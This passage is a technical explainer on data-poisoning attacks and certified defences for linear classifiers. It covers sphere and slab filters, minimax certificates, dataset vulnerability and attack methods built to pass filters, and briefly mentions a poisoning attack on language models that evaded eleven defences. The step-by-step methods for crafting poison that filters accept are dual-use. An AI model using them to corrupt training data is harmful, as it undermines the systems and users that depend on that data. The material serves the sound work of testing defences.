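4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on the point just found. Scale the weights down if they exceed the cap $\rho$.
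5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list has $\varepsilon n$ points.

The lowest value of $U$ is the certificate, and the list is an attack that a tester can run.

The hardest part is finding the worst accepted point. For hinge loss, this is the point with the lowest $y\,\theta^\top x$. A sphere filter on its own has a simple solution: start from the class average and go the full radius $r$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The loss there is

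$$1 - y\,\theta^\top\mu_y + r\|\theta\|,$$

as long as this is positive. If the class averages score 1.5 on the correct side, the weight vector has length 0.5 and the radius is 5, the largest accepted loss is $1 - 1.5 + 2.5 = 2$, as in the spam example. With a slab as well, the search becomes a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which the algorithm solves once for each label.

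The one-dimensional hinge example is small enough to follow by hand. It has 100 clean points at 1 and −1, and the filter discards inputs larger than 3. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attacker may add ten points. With a step size of 1 and a cap of 2 on the weight, the first five rounds are:

| Round | Weight | Clean loss | Largest accepted loss | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.61 |
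| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.54 |

In the first round, all accepted points have the same loss, and the algorithm happens to pick $x = -3$ with label +1. That point has the highest loss in every later round. While the weight is below 1, the clean points push it up by 1 per round and the poisoned point pushes it down by 0.3. When the weight is above 1, the clean points have no loss, so only the poisoned point moves it. None of the other five rounds gives a value below 0.43.

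The list now contains ten copies of the point at −3. A learner that trains on them and the clean data ends at a weight of 1, where each poisoned point has a loss of 4 and the combined loss is $40/100 = 0.40$. So $M$ lies between 0.40 and 0.43. An eleventh round would reach a weight of exactly 1 and lower $U$ to 0.40 too.

Yet this attack does no harm. At a weight of 1, the classifier classifies every clean point correctly with zero loss, and the whole 0.40 comes from the poisoned points. The attacker needs 34 points to reverse this classifier. The certificate can therefore greatly overstate the damage, even when it matches $M$ exactly.

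### Why the attack and the bound meet

The small game with two attacks and two models shows how the gap between the two orders of play can close. The attacker can put half its points into attack A and half into attack B, for a loss of 0.2 under either model. The learner can choose a model halfway between the two. If the loss changes in a straight line from one model to the other, this halfway model also has a loss of 0.2 under either attack, so both orders of play give 0.2. The algorithm does something similar by spreading its poisoned points over many rounds. Convexity ensures that the loss of an averaged model is never higher than the average loss of the models it combines.

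The formal guarantee uses regret, which compares an algorithm's total loss over a series of rounds with that of the best single model in hindsight. In each round the algorithm's loss is exactly $U$ at its current model, because it always faces the worst accepted point. The best single model in hindsight has the lowest total loss on the clean data and the whole list of collected points. That is the model $\tilde\theta$ that a learner would get by training on the attack. The average of $U$ over the rounds therefore exceeds the combined loss of the attack by exactly the average regret. The lowest $U$, written $U^*$, is no higher than the average, so

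$$U^* - \frac{1}{n}L(\tilde\theta; D_c \cup D_p)\ \le\ \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

In the ten-round example, $U$ averages 0.575 and the attack's combined loss is 0.40, so the average regret is 0.175. The actual gap is only 0.03.

With a suitable step size, the average regret falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, so quadrupling the number of poisoned points halves the guaranteed gap. It can fall faster if the cap on the weights keeps taking effect during the run. The guarantee applies to $M$, not the test loss. If the gap is small, no other attack can force a much higher combined loss, but another attack might do more harm to clean test points.

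### Results with oracle filters

Steinhardt and colleagues used this algorithm to obtain their approximate error limits of 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish for the oracle filter at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

These limits also show that the filter left the attacker little freedom. If $U$ is 0.07 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the largest accepted loss is at most about 0.23. The same calculation gives 0.33 for Dogfish. Both values are below 1, so the model behind each certificate predicts the given label for every point the filter could accept, even if an attacker chose that label.

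Except at small poisoning fractions, the trained models fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so nearly all of the combined loss came from clean points. The certificate was therefore close to the real clean loss. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, all of the loss came from the poison.

The algorithm's attack was also consistently stronger than two simpler ones. The first added copies of clean points with the opposite label, which did little harm, partly because the copies also had to lie inside the feasible set. The second moved its points by gradient steps, as Biggio and colleagues had done, and seemed to get stuck in local optima. Testing the filter with only these two attacks would have underestimated the loss it allows.

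The filter did much worse on the text datasets. On IMDB, the attack raised the test error from 12% to 23% at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, even though the filter used the true class averages. The high dimension and many irrelevant words leave room for harmful reviews that the filter accepts. The gap between the certificate and the attack was also wide on both IMDB and Enron.

The gap between the upper bound and the attack on text data comes from the rule that word counts must be whole numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped this rule to compute the upper bound, so the bound also covers impossible documents with fractional word counts, which can make it too high. They had to keep the rule to build an attack, but it makes finding the worst document the filter accepts very slow. On Enron, they used an approximate solution from an optimisation program. IMDB was too large even for that, so they computed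 fractional word counts and rounded them at random. Either shortcut can make the attack weaker than the best possible one.

The duality argument works for whole-number data as long as the algorithm finds the worst accepted document in every round, so a better solver could narrow the gap without new theory. Until then, the 23% error on IMDB shows that serious damage is possible, but the certificate gives little information about how much worse it could get.

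In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report later tests on Enron that support the same conclusion. Poisoning raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with sphere and slab filters.

### Filters that the attacker can move

The calculation becomes harder if the filter computes its class averages from the poisoned data. Each poisoned point then affects whether the filter accepts the others, so the worst attack on a fixed model may need points in several places. Steinhardt and colleagues show that four places are enough, two for each class. In each class, one point has a positive hinge loss, and the other has zero loss but can shift the class average. More places aren't needed because two points of the same kind can both be moved to their midpoint without changing the class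 average or the total loss, and the filter still accepts them.

The four poisoned points, the two clean class averages and the weight vector make seven vectors. The loss and the filter's rules depend only on the inner products between these vectors, which fit in a 7 by 7 matrix. For a given split of the poison among the four points, a solver can use this matrix to find the worst positions. The algorithm tries many random splits and keeps the highest loss it finds. This can miss the true maximum, which would make the computed bound slightly too low.

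The attack is also no longer guaranteed to match the bound. The filter may accept two attacks separately but reject a mixture of them, because the mixture produces different class averages. The bounds that certified both image datasets up to 5% poisoning come from this version of the method, so they are less certain than the oracle results.

### What the certificate needs

The calculation requires the clean data, which a deployed system can't separate from the poison, so the certificate can't guarantee that system's performance. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the certificate for the design stage. A team building an image classifier could run the calculation on several known image datasets, compare filters and thresholds, and deploy the filter that does best. The result carries over only as far as the new data resembles those datasets.

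The loss also has to be convex, because the argument for $U(\theta)$ depends on training finding the model with the lowest combined loss. With a non-convex loss, training can stop at a local minimum where the combined loss is higher than $U(\theta)$, and an attacker could choose points that make it stop there. The algorithm can still produce candidate attacks, but its bound is no longer valid.

The filter must also keep the important clean points. Removing 30% of each class, as in the illustration by Steinhardt and colleagues, departs considerably from the assumption that the learner trains on all its clean data. Tightening the threshold always lowers the largest accepted loss, which makes the certificate look better, but the certificate doesn't measure the harm from losing clean data. A designer who uses $U$ to choose a threshold therefore also needs to check the filtered model's accuracy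 on unfiltered clean data.

Finally, the method requires finding the worst point the filter accepts. This can be done for a fixed sphere and slab, but a training-loss filter uses a model trained on the poisoned data, so the set of points it accepts changes with the attack. Koh and colleagues left open whether the method could cover such filters.

### Later certificates

Researchers have since developed simpler bounds, covered attackers who adapt during training, and removed some of the approximations. Suya and colleagues avoid the search for a good $\theta$ by using the model the learner would get from clean data. They also replace the largest accepted loss with an overestimate based on the width of the feasible set along that model's weight vector. In the one-dimensional example, the allowed inputs run from −3 to 3, so the width is 6 and the estimated loss is 7. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this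 gives a bound of 0.70, compared with 0.40 from $U$. The formula is quick to calculate and shows how a narrower feasible set lowers the bound, but the clean model doesn't always give the tightest bound.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that updates its model after every new point. The attacker watches the model change and chooses each poisoned point accordingly, but only from a fixed set, which can represent the points an outlier filter accepts. The paper computes a certificate, which is an upper limit on the average loss over the long run. It gives certificates for a linear classifier with hinge loss and inputs of length at most 1, at poisoning levels of 1% to 5%. In tests on image data, three kinds of attack all produced losses below these limits.

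They also used the certificate as a design tool, as Steinhardt and colleagues recommend. They chose the learning rate and regularisation by balancing ordinary loss against certified loss on several pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, and then tested the learner on a different pair, 1 and 7.

*Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) applies the same reversal of minimum and maximum to databases. A learned index predicts where a record is stored from its key, often by linear regression, and poor predictions slow down searches. The attacker may add only keys between the smallest and largest legitimate ones, because keys outside that range would be easy to remove as outliers.

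In 3,000 test cases, their upper bound was on average only 3% above the error that a simple attack achieved, and never more than 25% above it. The match is close partly because the attacker here wants to raise the error over all keys, including the poisoned ones, so the bound doesn't have to use the combined loss as a stand-in for the clean loss. When the legitimate keys were spread thinly, most of the remaining gap came from reversing the minimum and maximum. When they were packed very densely, most of it came from allowing duplicate keys, which the real attack can't use. Allowing duplicates loosens the bound in the same way as ignoring the requirement that word counts in text be whole numbers.

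In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) try to compute the worst loss on the clean training points directly, without counting the loss on the poison. They use no filter, but every feature of a poisoned point must lie between 0 and 1, and the labels are fixed in advance. They replace the training problem with the condition that its gradient is zero, and a general solver narrows the gap between the loss from the best attack found and an upper limit on that loss. On eight datasets, their formulation gave substantially tighter limits than a more direct one in the same time, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult.

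Several certificates follow the training process. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) and its successor, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), calculate a range for the model's parameters after each training step that contains every value an allowed attack could produce. In the simplest case, this takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. The ranges can grow too wide to rule anything out, and *MIBP-Cert* (2024) keeps them narrower by solving a more exact optimisation problem. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) certifies individual predictions of kernel support vector machines and extends the method to some neural networks.

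*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the worst attack and the exact damage. The attacker replaces training points with others from a bounded region, which could be a sphere or slab with fixed averages. The result applies to one starting model and one order of the training data.

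So far the method works only on very small problems. All the experiments used linear models, and the largest dataset had 320 training points. On a dataset of 100 points where the attacker could only flip labels, the solver proved the exact worst case within an hour for up to five flips. With more flips, it still produced a valid limit on the worst case, but not its exact value. On these small datasets, the earlier methods that track parameter ranges could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

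## Why harmful points can pass, and why datasets differ

A filter can work as designed and still let harmful points through, because the feasible set (the region the filter accepts) covers more space than the clean data. A filter is specific if this region fits closely around the clean data. The sphere and slab filters are not very specific. Each accepts a simple shape with a centre and a width, which includes large areas where no clean point lies. An attacker can place points there that resemble nothing in the real data, and the filter will keep them.

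### Accepted regions with no clean data

Suppose the clean inputs have $d$ independent, normally distributed features, each with variance 1. A point's squared distance from the mean is the sum of $d$ squared deviations, which average 1 each, so a typical point lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. For $d = 10{,}000$, this distance is 100, and nearly all clean points lie between 98 and 102 from the mean. A sphere filter that removes the farthest 5% therefore needs a radius of about 101.

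In any one direction, however, clean points hardly ever lie more than 4 or 5 standard deviations from the average. Their total distance of 100 comes from 10,000 small deviations combined. The filter measures only this total, so it also accepts a point that no clean dataset of realistic size would contain, such as one that lies 100 standard deviations out in a single direction and exactly at the average in all the others.

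Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use this example to show how far such points can move an average. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data sits at distance $\sqrt{d}$ in the same direction, the average shifts by about

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the shift is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ standard deviation. In 25 dimensions it would be only 0.05.

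Poisoned points can even be closer to the average than clean ones. With three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, the computed average moves 2.9 units towards the poisoned points, which are then 97.1 units from it. A typical clean point is still about 100 units away, so a filter that discards the farthest 5% of points would remove only clean ones.

Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that in high dimensions, outliers that can't be identified individually can still move the average a long way. The damage comes from many points pulling in the same direction. If an attacker adds 100 points to 10,000 clean ones, all in the same direction and at distance 100 from the clean average, the average shifts by about 1. The shift would be only about 0.1 if the points lay in random directions, because they would mostly cancel out.

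Other simple rules have the same weakness. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) describes a pruning step that removes any point that is far from more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of the others. It keeps all the clean points with high probability, but it also keeps poisoned points at a distance of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ from the average. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the feature-by-feature median and the geometric median can both be wrong by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For normally distributed data, the best possible estimator's error is proportional to $\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions, so the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is avoidable.

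### From a shifted average to a wrong classifier

A shift of a few standard deviations matters if the classes are close together. Suppose the class averages lie at 1 and −1 on the first of 10,000 features and are equal on all the others. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearer average gets 16% of clean inputs wrong. An attacker then adds three poisoned points for every 100 clean positive ones. The poisoned points are labeled positive and lie 100 units from the positive average along the second feature, which is unrelated to the class.

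The positive average moves 2.9 units along the second feature, so the classifier starts to use that feature, and the error rises to 39%. Even an oracle filter with both a sphere and a slab would accept these points, because their distance is typical and the slab measures only the first feature, where they match the positive average exactly. With 25 features instead of 10,000, the same attack has to stay within about 5 units, and the error remains at 16%.

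A support vector machine would resist this attack because it doesn't use the averages directly. It could classify the poisoned points correctly without relying on the second feature. To harm it, the attacker must add points that conflict with the weights needed to classify the clean data.

*The poison of dimensionality* describes a similar imbalance for linear and logistic regression. In high dimensions, the gradient of a random honest example is almost at right angles to the direction the model should move, so each honest example contributes little. An attacker can point every poisoned input exactly in the harmful direction, so each one misleads the model roughly $\sqrt{D}$ times as much as an honest example informs it, where $D$ is the number of parameters. An attacker who can only flip labels doesn't control the direction, and so loses this advantage.

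The same paper also describes an attack on linear regression in which the attacker draws inputs from the same distribution as the clean ones and labels them with the values that the target model would predict. A filter that examines only the inputs could not remove these points. The attack works against a learner that combines gradients using a geometric median.

### Irrelevant features in text

Features unrelated to the class widen the sphere without helping the model tell classes apart. If every feature has variance 1, a filter that keeps 95% of a class needs a radius of about 2 with one relevant feature, 11 with 99 irrelevant features added, and 101 with 9,999 added. An attacker can use the whole radius to move a point along the relevant feature.

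A slab prevents this if the model's weight vector points along the line between the class averages, but in practice the two directions differ. If they are 30 degrees apart, the attacker can move a point at right angles to the line without changing its slab score. Each unit of that movement can change the model's score half as much as a unit along the weight vector would.

Rare words create this kind of gap in text. Suppose a word occurs in five of 12,500 positive film reviews and in no negative ones. The class averages for that word differ by only 0.0004, so adding 150 such words to a poisoned review raises its slab score by about 0.06. A common word such as "great" might occur in 40% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, so a single occurrence would add 0.2. The rare words therefore barely change the slab score, but each contributes as much to the hinge-loss gradient as a common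 word does.

Steinhardt and colleagues plotted the two extremes, MNIST-1-7 and IMDB, with their filters. Relative to the region the filter accepts, the class averages are far apart in MNIST-1-7 but close together in IMDB. The IMDB result fits the earlier explanation that irrelevant words leave room for harmful reviews.

### Separation, spread and size

Suya and colleagues turned this comparison into numbers. A linear model classifies an input by its score, so they measure everything along the weight vector $w$ of a model trained on clean data:

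- **Projected separation** is the difference between the average scores of the two classes, $|\mathbb{E}_+[w^\top x] - \mathbb{E}_-[w^\top x]|$.
- **Projected spread** is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, combined over the two classes.
- **Projected size** is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any accepted input can have, $\max_F w^\top x - \min_F w^\top x$.

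Doubling the weights doubles the separation, spread and size, so only their ratios are comparable across datasets. Separation divided by spread shows how much the classes overlap. Separation divided by size shows how far apart the classes are relative to the room the attacker has to place poisoned points. A high value of either ratio should make a dataset harder to poison.

Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly for a one-dimensional case. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, inputs must lie between $-u$ and $u$, and the learner uses hinge loss with a weight of either 1 or −1 and a free intercept. The best attack puts all its points at the two ends of the range with the wrong labels. The poison then either shifts the decision boundary or reverses the classifier.

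If the class averages lie at equal distances on either side of zero, the condition for reversal is simple. A poisoned point at the wrong end has a loss of $1 + u$, and the classifier reverses once

$$\varepsilon(1 + u)\ \ge\ \text{clean loss when reversed} - \text{clean loss when correct}.$$

The next table applies the theorem at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ to two datasets with a standard deviation of 1.

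| Distance between class averages | Clean error | Error just before reversal | Reverses when $u$ reaches | Error after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 96 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 27 | 69.1% |

When the classes are farther apart, the attacker needs much more extreme points. Below the threshold, the attack achieves almost nothing. An ordinary SVM is easier to reverse than these figures suggest, because it can also shrink its weight. In the earlier hinge example without an intercept, one poisoned point had to be 100 units away. If the weight could only be 1 or −1, the point would have to be 199 units away.

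For other distributions and dimensions, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the error, the simplified minimax bound described earlier:

$$\text{error} \ \le\ \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,(1 + \text{projected size})$$

for hinge loss. Well-separated classes with little spread reduce the first term, and a small feasible set reduces the second. The limit is far from tight. Even after searching for the weight vector that gave the lowest value, they obtained 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at 3% poisoning without a filter, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. The ratios are therefore more useful for ranking datasets than for predicting an error rate.

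### How the benchmark datasets compare

Suya and colleagues ran several strong attacks on linear SVMs without filters, at 3% poisoning. The attacks mostly did similar damage on the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the result of the best attack on each dataset.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase from poisoning (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
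|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The range of possible scores is about four times the distance between the classes on the easiest digit pairs, but about 100 times on Enron. A few poisoned Enron emails can therefore have far more extreme scores than ordinary spam.

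Clean error is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a dataset is to poisoning. For the last row, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails nearest the decision boundary, which lowered the clean error to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33 points. Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, has by far the highest clean error but is among the hardest to poison.

Adult fits the pattern only because the ratios exclude test points that the clean model misclassified. Those points were left out because poisoning can't cause new errors among them. With all test points included, Adult's separation-to-spread ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Including them makes much less difference for the other datasets in the table.

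The Dogfish result also depends on which images are used to measure the error. The attacker knew the test images and tuned the poison so closely to them that the test error reached 31.8%, while the error on clean training images was only 6.5%. Suya and colleagues therefore reported errors on both sets of images to better indicate the damage on new data. On the test images alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

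The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so its error figure comes from Koh and colleagues, whose learners used filters. IMDB has the lowest separation-to-size ratio, 0.002, but its error rose by less than 20 points. The filters may explain part of the difference from Enron. IMDB's classes also overlap less than Enron's, as measured by the separation-to-spread ratio, which is 2.57 for IMDB.

Enron's low separation-to-spread ratio also needs careful interpretation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a ratio of 1.18 would imply a clean error of about 28%, almost ten times the actual error. A small number of emails with extreme scores, perhaps because they are very long, probably account for much of the spread.

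The seven rows are also not all independent, since three use pairs of MNIST digits and two use versions of Enron. And a dataset that is robust on average can still contain vulnerable individual points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two of its thousands of training labels were changed.

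### What the filters changed

Suya and colleagues repeated the test with sphere and slab filters on three of the datasets. They used 10% poisoning for MNIST-1-7 because 3% caused little damage for the filters to prevent.

| Dataset | Poisoning | Clean error, without → with filters | Increase from poisoning, without → with filters | Separation ÷ size, without → with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
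| MNIST-1-7 | 10% | 1.2% → 2.4% | 7.7 → 1.0 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Dogfish | 3% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 8.7 → 4.3 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| Enron | 3% | 2.9% → 3.2% | 31.9 → 25.6 | 0.01 → 0.11 |

On Enron, the filters raised the separation-to-size ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, so the range of accepted scores shrank from about 100 times the distance between the classes to about nine times. But the error under attack fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%, so the filters prevented a fifth of the damage. On MNIST-1-7, the filters prevented most of the damage but doubled the clean error.

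The size of the feasible set alone can't explain the remaining damage on Enron. With filters, Enron has a higher separation-to-size ratio than Dogfish without them (0.11 compared with 0.05), but its error still rises about three times as much. The datasets differ more in separation relative to spread, which stayed at 1.18 on Enron after filtering and is 5.14 on Dogfish. Filters can limit how extreme the poisoned points are, but on Enron they did not reduce the overlap between the classes.

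### Changing one property at a time

The comparison between datasets shows a correlation, but digits and emails differ in many other ways, and Suya and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect. They did run two small experiments that altered the MNIST-1-7 dataset itself.

In the first, they let poisoned images have pixel values above the normal maximum of 1. The clean data stayed the same, so only the projected size changed.

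| Highest pixel value allowed | Separation ÷ size | Increase in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

Such images would be invalid in practice, but the experiment is good evidence that a larger feasible set allows more damage on this dataset. It also shows how much an input rule can contribute to security, since a system that didn't check the pixel range would be easier to poison even with the same clean data and clean accuracy.

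In the second experiment, they replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it. The separation between the classes divided by their spread fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the damage rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. The separation-to-size ratio also fell, from 0.23 to 0.12, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of overlap. But when this ratio fell to 0.12 in the first experiment and the overlap stayed the same, the damage was only 3.6 points. Most of the extra damage in the second experiment therefore probably came from the classes being closer together relative to their spread.

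### Better features, and fewer of them

If overlap matters this much, changing the features may help a learner more than tightening the filter. Suya and colleagues tested this on photographs of trucks and ships from CIFAR-10. They trained neural networks on clean images, used them to convert each photograph into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on those features. The networks were LeNet, a small older design, and ResNet-18, a deeper one that they saved at several stages of training. Each feature of a poisoned point had to stay between that feature's lowest and highest values in the clean data.

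Both ratios rose and poisoning did less damage with the deeper network and longer training. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But these networks had been trained on images of trucks and ships, which a real learner's feature extractor might not have been. When Suya and colleagues left those two classes out of training, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation relative to spread and −0.90 for separation relative to size. Poisoning still generally did less damage when ResNet-18 was trained for longer.

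The experiment compared only a few networks, and the two ratios usually improved together, so it can't show which one mattered more. It also assumed that nobody had poisoned the network's training data. Learners who use a pretrained network this way have to trust the data it was trained on, as well as filter their own data.

*The poison of dimensionality* tests another option, reducing the number of features, with robust averages of the gradients instead of outlier filters. On simulated data with 5,000 honest examples, adding features first lowered the error and then raised it, eventually above that of an untrained model. The best number of features was smaller with more poisoned examples. Linear classifiers on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, showed the same pattern with no more than 1% poisoning.

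The attacker in these experiments supplied harmful gradients directly instead of finding images that produce them, so a real poisoner might do less damage. The result suggests testing whether a spam filter needs all of its rare words. Dropping words that hardly affect clean accuracy would shrink the sphere's radius and give an attacker fewer directions to exploit, though a spammer could still misuse the remaining words.

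## Testing the filter against attacks designed for it

After choosing features, a filter and a threshold, a defender still needs to know how much damage gets through. Running published attacks against the filter is a weak test, because the people who designed most of those attacks did not have a filter in mind. The poisoned points in these attacks often lie far from the clean data, where almost any filter catches them.

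Koh and colleagues tried several existing attacks on their five filters, and none got past all of them. On the Enron spam data, an older gradient-based attack could not push the test error above 10%, even after they modified it to keep its points inside the feasible set. Their own attacks raised it to 24% against the same filters, with the same number of poisoned emails. A defender who tested only against the older attack would have seen about a third of the damage.

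Later work shows the same pattern. According to *TraceGuard* (2026), adaptive attacks have repeatedly shrunk the differences that filters rely on without becoming less effective. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a filter for text-summarisation data that found 90.4% of the poisoned examples in an ordinary test, but only 73.8% when the attacker spread them evenly across the range of scores the filter uses. A separate check of the trained models still flagged every poisoned one. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack on language models that survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

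### How Koh and colleagues set up their test

The attacker could add up to 3% poisoned data and knew the clean data, the test data and the training method, but not which filter it would face. Koh and colleagues ran every attack separately against five filters (sphere, slab, training-loss, subspace and nearest-neighbour), each of which removed 5% of each class. They judged an attack by the lowest test error it caused across the five, so an attack that got past four filters but failed against the fifth counted as a failure.

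The attacks combine two ideas, one for each kind of filter. The nearest-neighbour, subspace and training-loss filters can classify a point differently when a few similar points are added, so the attacker places the poisoned points close together. The sphere and slab filters depend on class averages, which 3% poisoning barely moves, so the attacker can treat their boundaries as fixed and search for the most harmful points inside them.

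### Why two locations are enough

Earlier examples showed that a tight enough group of points can get past the nearest-neighbour filter, and a large enough group can get past the subspace filter. Grouping points also helps them get past the training-loss filter. Fitting fifty identical points lowers the total training loss more than fitting one, so the model tends to fit them, and the loss on each point falls.

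Crowding might seem to cost the attacker something, since a more spread-out attack could do more harm. Koh and colleagues prove that it costs nothing for a two-class SVM or logistic regression. If any set of poisoned points makes the learner choose a model $\hat\theta$, then points at only two locations, one for each class, can produce the same model, and the attacker needs no more points than before. For an SVM the argument runs as follows:

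1. At $\hat\theta$, the gradients of all the points and of the regularisation penalty sum to zero. A positive poisoned point with a score below 1 contributes $-x$. A positive point with a score above 1 contributes nothing, so the attacker can drop it.
2. Suppose $k$ positive poisoned points still pull on the model. The attacker replaces them with $k$ copies of their average, which contribute the same total.
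3. If the accepted region for the class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, the average also passes the filter. Its score is an average of scores below 1, so it still pulls at full strength.
4. The attacker does the same for the negative class. The gradients still sum to zero, and the regularised loss has only one minimum, so training produces $\hat\theta$ again.

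The sphere, slab, subspace and training-loss filters all accept convex regions when their boundaries are fixed. The nearest-neighbour filter does not, but tight groups of points pass it anyway. The proof may require fractional numbers of copies, which the attacker has to round. It also assumes that the filter's boundaries stay fixed while the attacker merges its points. A real filter's boundaries will shift, though Koh and colleagues expect this to favour the attacker, since crowded points tend to look more normal.

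The theorem also greatly reduces the computation needed to find an attack. An attacker searching over 124 separate Enron emails has to choose 634,384 word counts, but only 10,232 when searching over two locations. With more classes the attacker needs more locations, up to $k(k-1)$ for an SVM with $k$ classes, or 90 for the ten digits.

### Three ways to find the most harmful points

The attacker's problem is to choose poisoned points $D_p$ that

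$$\text{maximise } L(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_p \subseteq F, \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p).$$

Designing these attacks is hard because the poisoned points affect the test loss only through the trained model, so the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each change to them. Koh and colleagues developed three approximate solutions.

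The influence attack improves the points step by step. For a poisoned point $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$, it calculates how the test loss would change if the point moved slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde x} = -\,g_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 \ell(\hat\theta; \tilde x, \tilde y)}{\partial \theta\, \partial \tilde x}.$$

The last factor measures how moving the point changes its pull on the weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts the change in pull into a change in the weights. The vector $g_{\text{test}}$ gives the effect of that change on the test loss. The attack moves the point in the most harmful direction, returns it to the nearest location the filter accepts, retrains the model and repeats. This process is slow, and it can stop at a location that is more harmful than those nearby but not the most harmful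 overall.

The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for a minimum, starts from the other end. The attacker first picks a bad model that it wants the learner to end up with. Koh and colleagues call the weights of this model decoy parameters, $\theta_d$. (They have nothing to do with the decoy points that use up a filter's removal quota.) With the target fixed, no retraining is necessary. The attacker only needs points whose pull cancels everything else at $\theta_d$:

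$$g_c(\theta_d) + \lambda\theta_d - \varepsilon_+ x_+ + \varepsilon_- x_- = 0.$$

Here $g_c$ is the average gradient of the clean points, and $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ are the poisoning fractions for each class. The attack tries several splits of the poisoning budget between the classes. For each split, a standard solver finds the points the filter accepts that bring the left side closest to zero.

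In the one-dimensional hinge example with an input limit of 3, an attacker with a poisoning fraction of $\varepsilon = 0.03$ cannot reach a target weight of −0.2. The clean gradient there is −1, and poisoned points at −3 with label +1 contribute $3\varepsilon$, or 0.09. Cancelling the clean gradient would take a poisoning fraction of one third.

A useful decoy therefore has a high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well. Koh and colleagues found candidates by adding copies of test points with flipped labels to the clean data and training on the mixture. They produced 99 candidates for Enron by varying which test points they flipped and how many copies they added. They then dropped a candidate if another had both a higher test error and a lower training loss, which left 48.

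The min-max attack builds on the algorithm that Steinhardt and colleagues used for their certificate, which repeatedly adds the accepted point with the highest loss. At small poisoning fractions this can waste the poisoned points, because the learner may leave them misclassified. In the hinge example, ten points at −3 produced a high combined loss but no errors on clean data. Points with a high loss are also easy to remove with a training-loss filter, which limited the older attack to an error of 10.0% on Enron.

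Koh and colleagues fixed both problems by also requiring each poisoned point to have a loss of at most 0.25 under the decoy parameters. The attack then looks for points that the current model gets badly wrong and the decoy gets right. Training on these points moves the model towards the decoy, which lowers their loss, so the training-loss filter keeps them. With this rule, the error on Enron rose from 10.0% to 23.7%.

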